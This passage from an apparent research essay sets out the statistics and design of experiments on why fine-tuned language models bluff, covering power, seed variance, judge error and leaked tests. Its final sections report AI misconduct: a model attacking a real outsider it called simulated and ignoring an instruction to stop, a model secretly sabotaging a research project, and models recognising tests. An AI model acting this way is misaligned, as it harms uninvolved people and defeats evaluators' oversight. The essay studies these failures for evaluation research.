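$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 15% and 3%,

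$$n\approx\frac{(0.793+0.333)^2}{0.12^2}\approx 88.$$

Detecting smaller differences takes many more episodes. Telling 15% from 7.5% takes about 280 episodes, so the test has 300 questions of each kind. Published rates of broad misalignment are often below 1%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

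Asking one question 88 times doesn't give 88 independent episodes. If the model bluffs about a particular Hungarian poet once, it will probably do so again, and repeating that question adds little information about how it answers others. If a researcher takes $m$ answers to each question and the answers to one question have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of answers needed is multiplied by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as $1+\rho(m-1)$. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. Ninety answers to nine questions are therefore equivalent to about 16 independent ones, and matching 88 independent answers would take 49 questions with ten answers each.

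The correction can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Reworded versions of a question aren't independent either. Kaplan used six versions of each question and found that the correlation between them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. On this reasoning, the eight questions Betley and colleagues used to measure emergent misalignment count as eight independent units, however many answers a researcher collects.

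Miller also recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question. If their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference between them.

Asking more questions measures one trained model more precisely, but it can't show whether repeating the training would produce a similar model. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six speech-recognition models whose training differed only in the random seed. Their error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another on familiar speech but up to 8.57 points apart on speech from another source. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training in answer style increased stereotyped answers in all three runs, but by 1.24 points in one and 0.57 in another.

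Repeating only the fine-tuning may not be enough, because the pretrained model also came from a single run. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In each training example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. When a test question mixed the two groups, the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although their pretraining losses had all ended within 5% of one another. Accuracy on the practised kind of question didn't reveal which models would fail. For most of the models they fine-tuned repeatedly, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

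These results came from tiny models in an artificial world, but they are a good reason to use more than one base model. The researchers could use three, with two fine-tuning runs per arm on each, for a total of 48 runs. They would have to sort the questions separately for each base model, since their knowledge differs.

Suppose that after subtracting each base model's average, the bluffing rates of runs in the same arm have a standard deviation of 6 points. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide for a study to detect it with 80% power. Each setting of each factor covers 24 runs, so the smallest detectable average effect is

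$$2.8\times6\sqrt{\tfrac1{24}+\tfrac1{24}}\approx 4.8\text{ points}.$$

An interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, is harder to detect. Estimating it requires comparing four groups of 12 runs, and the smallest detectable interaction is about 9.7 points.

### Reading an invented result

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is an average over six training runs.

| Number on unknown questions | Contexts | Later feedback | Bluffing (%) | Needless admissions (%) |
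|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | No | 80 | 30 |
| Always | 1 | Yes | 78 | 62 |
| Always | 12 | No | 76 | 34 |
| Always | 12 | Yes | 74 | 66 |
| Sometimes broken | 1 | No | 40 | 8 |
| Sometimes broken | 1 | Yes | 15 | 6 |
| Sometimes broken | 12 | No | 28 | 7 |
| Sometimes broken | 12 | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Reference group | – | – | 82 | 4 |

A factor's main effect is the difference between the average of the four arms with one setting and the average of the four with the other. Breaking the cue lowers bluffing from 77% to 21.5%, by far the largest effect in the table. Needless admissions also fall, so the models have not just learned to say "I don't know" more often. Both results support the cue hypothesis.

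Feedback lowers bluffing by 25 points where training broke the cue but by only 2 points where it didn't, so the 13.5-point average describes none of the arms. The interaction is the 23-point difference, well above the smallest the experiment can detect. Needless admissions explain this interaction. In the arms where the number always marked unknown questions, feedback preserved the habit of following the number. Without feedback, that habit faded too, and bluffing stayed close to the reference group's rate. Also testing every model just before the later training would let the researchers calculate how much persisted.

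The first four rows give the clean test of the variety hypothesis, because there the number stays tied to ignorance in every context. In these rows, training in twelve contexts lowers bluffing by only 4 points, with a 90% interval from about 0 to 8, so the result neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis. The average reduction across all rows is 8 points because variety seems to help more, by 12 points, when training has broken the link between the number and ignorance. However, the 8-point difference between these two effects is too small for this experiment to establish.

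### Adding the concept as a fourth factor

The same design can test whether teaching a concept works better than giving more examples. Before fine-tuning, the researchers would train half the models in each arm on documents that explain why admitting ignorance matters, for example because people act on what they are told and can't see which answers were guesses. They would train the other half on documents of the same length that describe an assistant admitting ignorance in particular cases, without giving reasons. This doubles the arms to sixteen. With three runs per arm, the researchers still need only 48 runs, and they can estimate the main effects as precisely as before because each estimate still compares 24 runs with 24. Three runs are too few to say much about any single arm, though.

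The worked cases have to keep the reference number on every question whose answer is unknown. If the assistant in the documents admitted ignorance when there was no number, the documents themselves would break the link between the number and admitting ignorance. The documents about the concept shouldn't mention reference numbers.

If a concept helps a model interpret ambiguous examples, it should reduce bluffing most where the number always marked unknown questions in training. It has less to add where training broke that cue, because the examples there already favour honesty. The concept has failed if copies that read it can explain why guessing is harmful but bluff as often as copies that read worked cases. The copies that endorsed the Charter while hiring the cheapest crew showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

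### Lost ability, faulty judges and leaked tests

A model may bluff because it can no longer tell what it knows. To check, the researchers ask it in a neutral setting how likely its answers are to be right, and see whether it gives higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones. They need to measure knowledge separately, because a model that knows more may not be better at telling which of its answers are right. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy alongside AUROC, a score for how well a signal separates two groups, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Among four runs of one training method, the run with the highest accuracy, 0.699, tied for the lowest AUROC, 0.770. If a model in the experiment knows the facts and its stated probabilities are sound, but it still bluffs in the test, it has kept the ability to tell what it knows but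 lost the disposition to act on it.

Replies can admit ignorance in many ways, so another model usually has to judge whether they do. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons. More questions would therefore have improved precision more than a better judge. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and the same judge labelled only 77% of a set of deliberately harmful medical answers as harmful. Li and colleagues, who predicted misalignment from distance inside the model, compared their judge with human scores on 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. That may be good enough for averages over many prompts, but the score of any single answer is doubtful.

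Errors that are equally common in every arm mostly shrink the differences between arms, but unequal errors can create differences. Suppose two arms both bluff on 10% of unknown questions and admit ignorance on the rest. If the judge mistakes 5% of one arm's admissions for bluffs, that arm's measured bluffing rate will be 14.5%. If it mistakes 15% of the other's, perhaps because models trained in twelve contexts phrase them less predictably, the measured rate will be 23.5%. To catch this, people should label a sample of replies from every arm without knowing which arm each came from.

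The researchers can check the whole procedure by testing each model twice and comparing the two sets of results, since the true difference is zero. When Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings, the difference on one group of questions averaged 0.6 points, and two of the 40 intervals excluded zero, the number expected by chance.

Test questions can also leak into training. One of the twelve contexts might closely resemble a test context, or a model that writes training data might reproduce a test question. The researchers should search the data for both exact and reworded copies of the questions, and write some of the test only after training has finished. They should also search for documents that discuss the experiment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that what models learn about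 evaluations in training may make them behave more safely, even when they never mention being tested.

Reasoning before answering can also hide the effects of training. Many models can reason at length before they answer, and operators can switch this off to save money. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, then asked it questions about whether it would seek more resources or power than its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave acceptable answers about as often as a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the rate was 30 points lower. Just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. An experimenter who tested only the default setting could conclude that the training had done nothing, so every arm needs testing with reasoning on and off.

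### When a model recognises the test

The most serious problem is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell when this is happening. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a person who had nothing to do with the test, and wrote that this person was part of the simulation. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

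In October, the institute published a replay of the incident in a simulation with no internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on and inserted up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the person was real and outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

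After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that continuing would harm a real person and was not allowed. Yet with all sixteen additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25. Six of the seven models compared often continued in situations where, when asked separately, they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap between the models' answers and their actions in just three models.

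Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about training to settle this. Their results do show that asking a model what it should do is a poor substitute for watching what it does. In the uncertainty experiment, the researchers should therefore ask each model in a separate conversation whether it knows the answer, and report the result in addition to the bluffing rate.

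The institute also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. The newer models also mentioned in their reasoning that this might be an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising tests. They also had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it suspected a simulation so often. In the 100 scenarios, its reasoning called its tool results fabricated 89% of the time.

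Counting such remarks underestimates how often models recognize a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six open models it examined, researchers could detect from internal activity whether the model was being tested, though far from perfectly. In one family of models, this signal was present before fine-tuning.

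Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and a 2026 study of open reasoning models in which such changes had little effect on their answers. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) staged a scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, but the researchers acknowledge that groups this small are weak evidence either way.

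Another advantage of starting with a harmless disposition is that a question about a poet's birthplace doesn't look much like a safety test. It can still look like a quiz, though, and a model may have learned that quizzes reward guessing. The researchers can ask each question in two forms, once as a quiz question and once as part of ordinary work, such as a half-finished email that needs the fact. If breaking the cue lowers bluffing equally in both forms, it's unlikely that the models are behaving differently because they recognize a test. If it lowers bluffing only in the quizzes, the models may have learned to behave well when tested.

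Bad results still matter when a model believes it is being tested, because it may be wrong. Mythos 5 called its target simulated when the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says that nothing around it is real.
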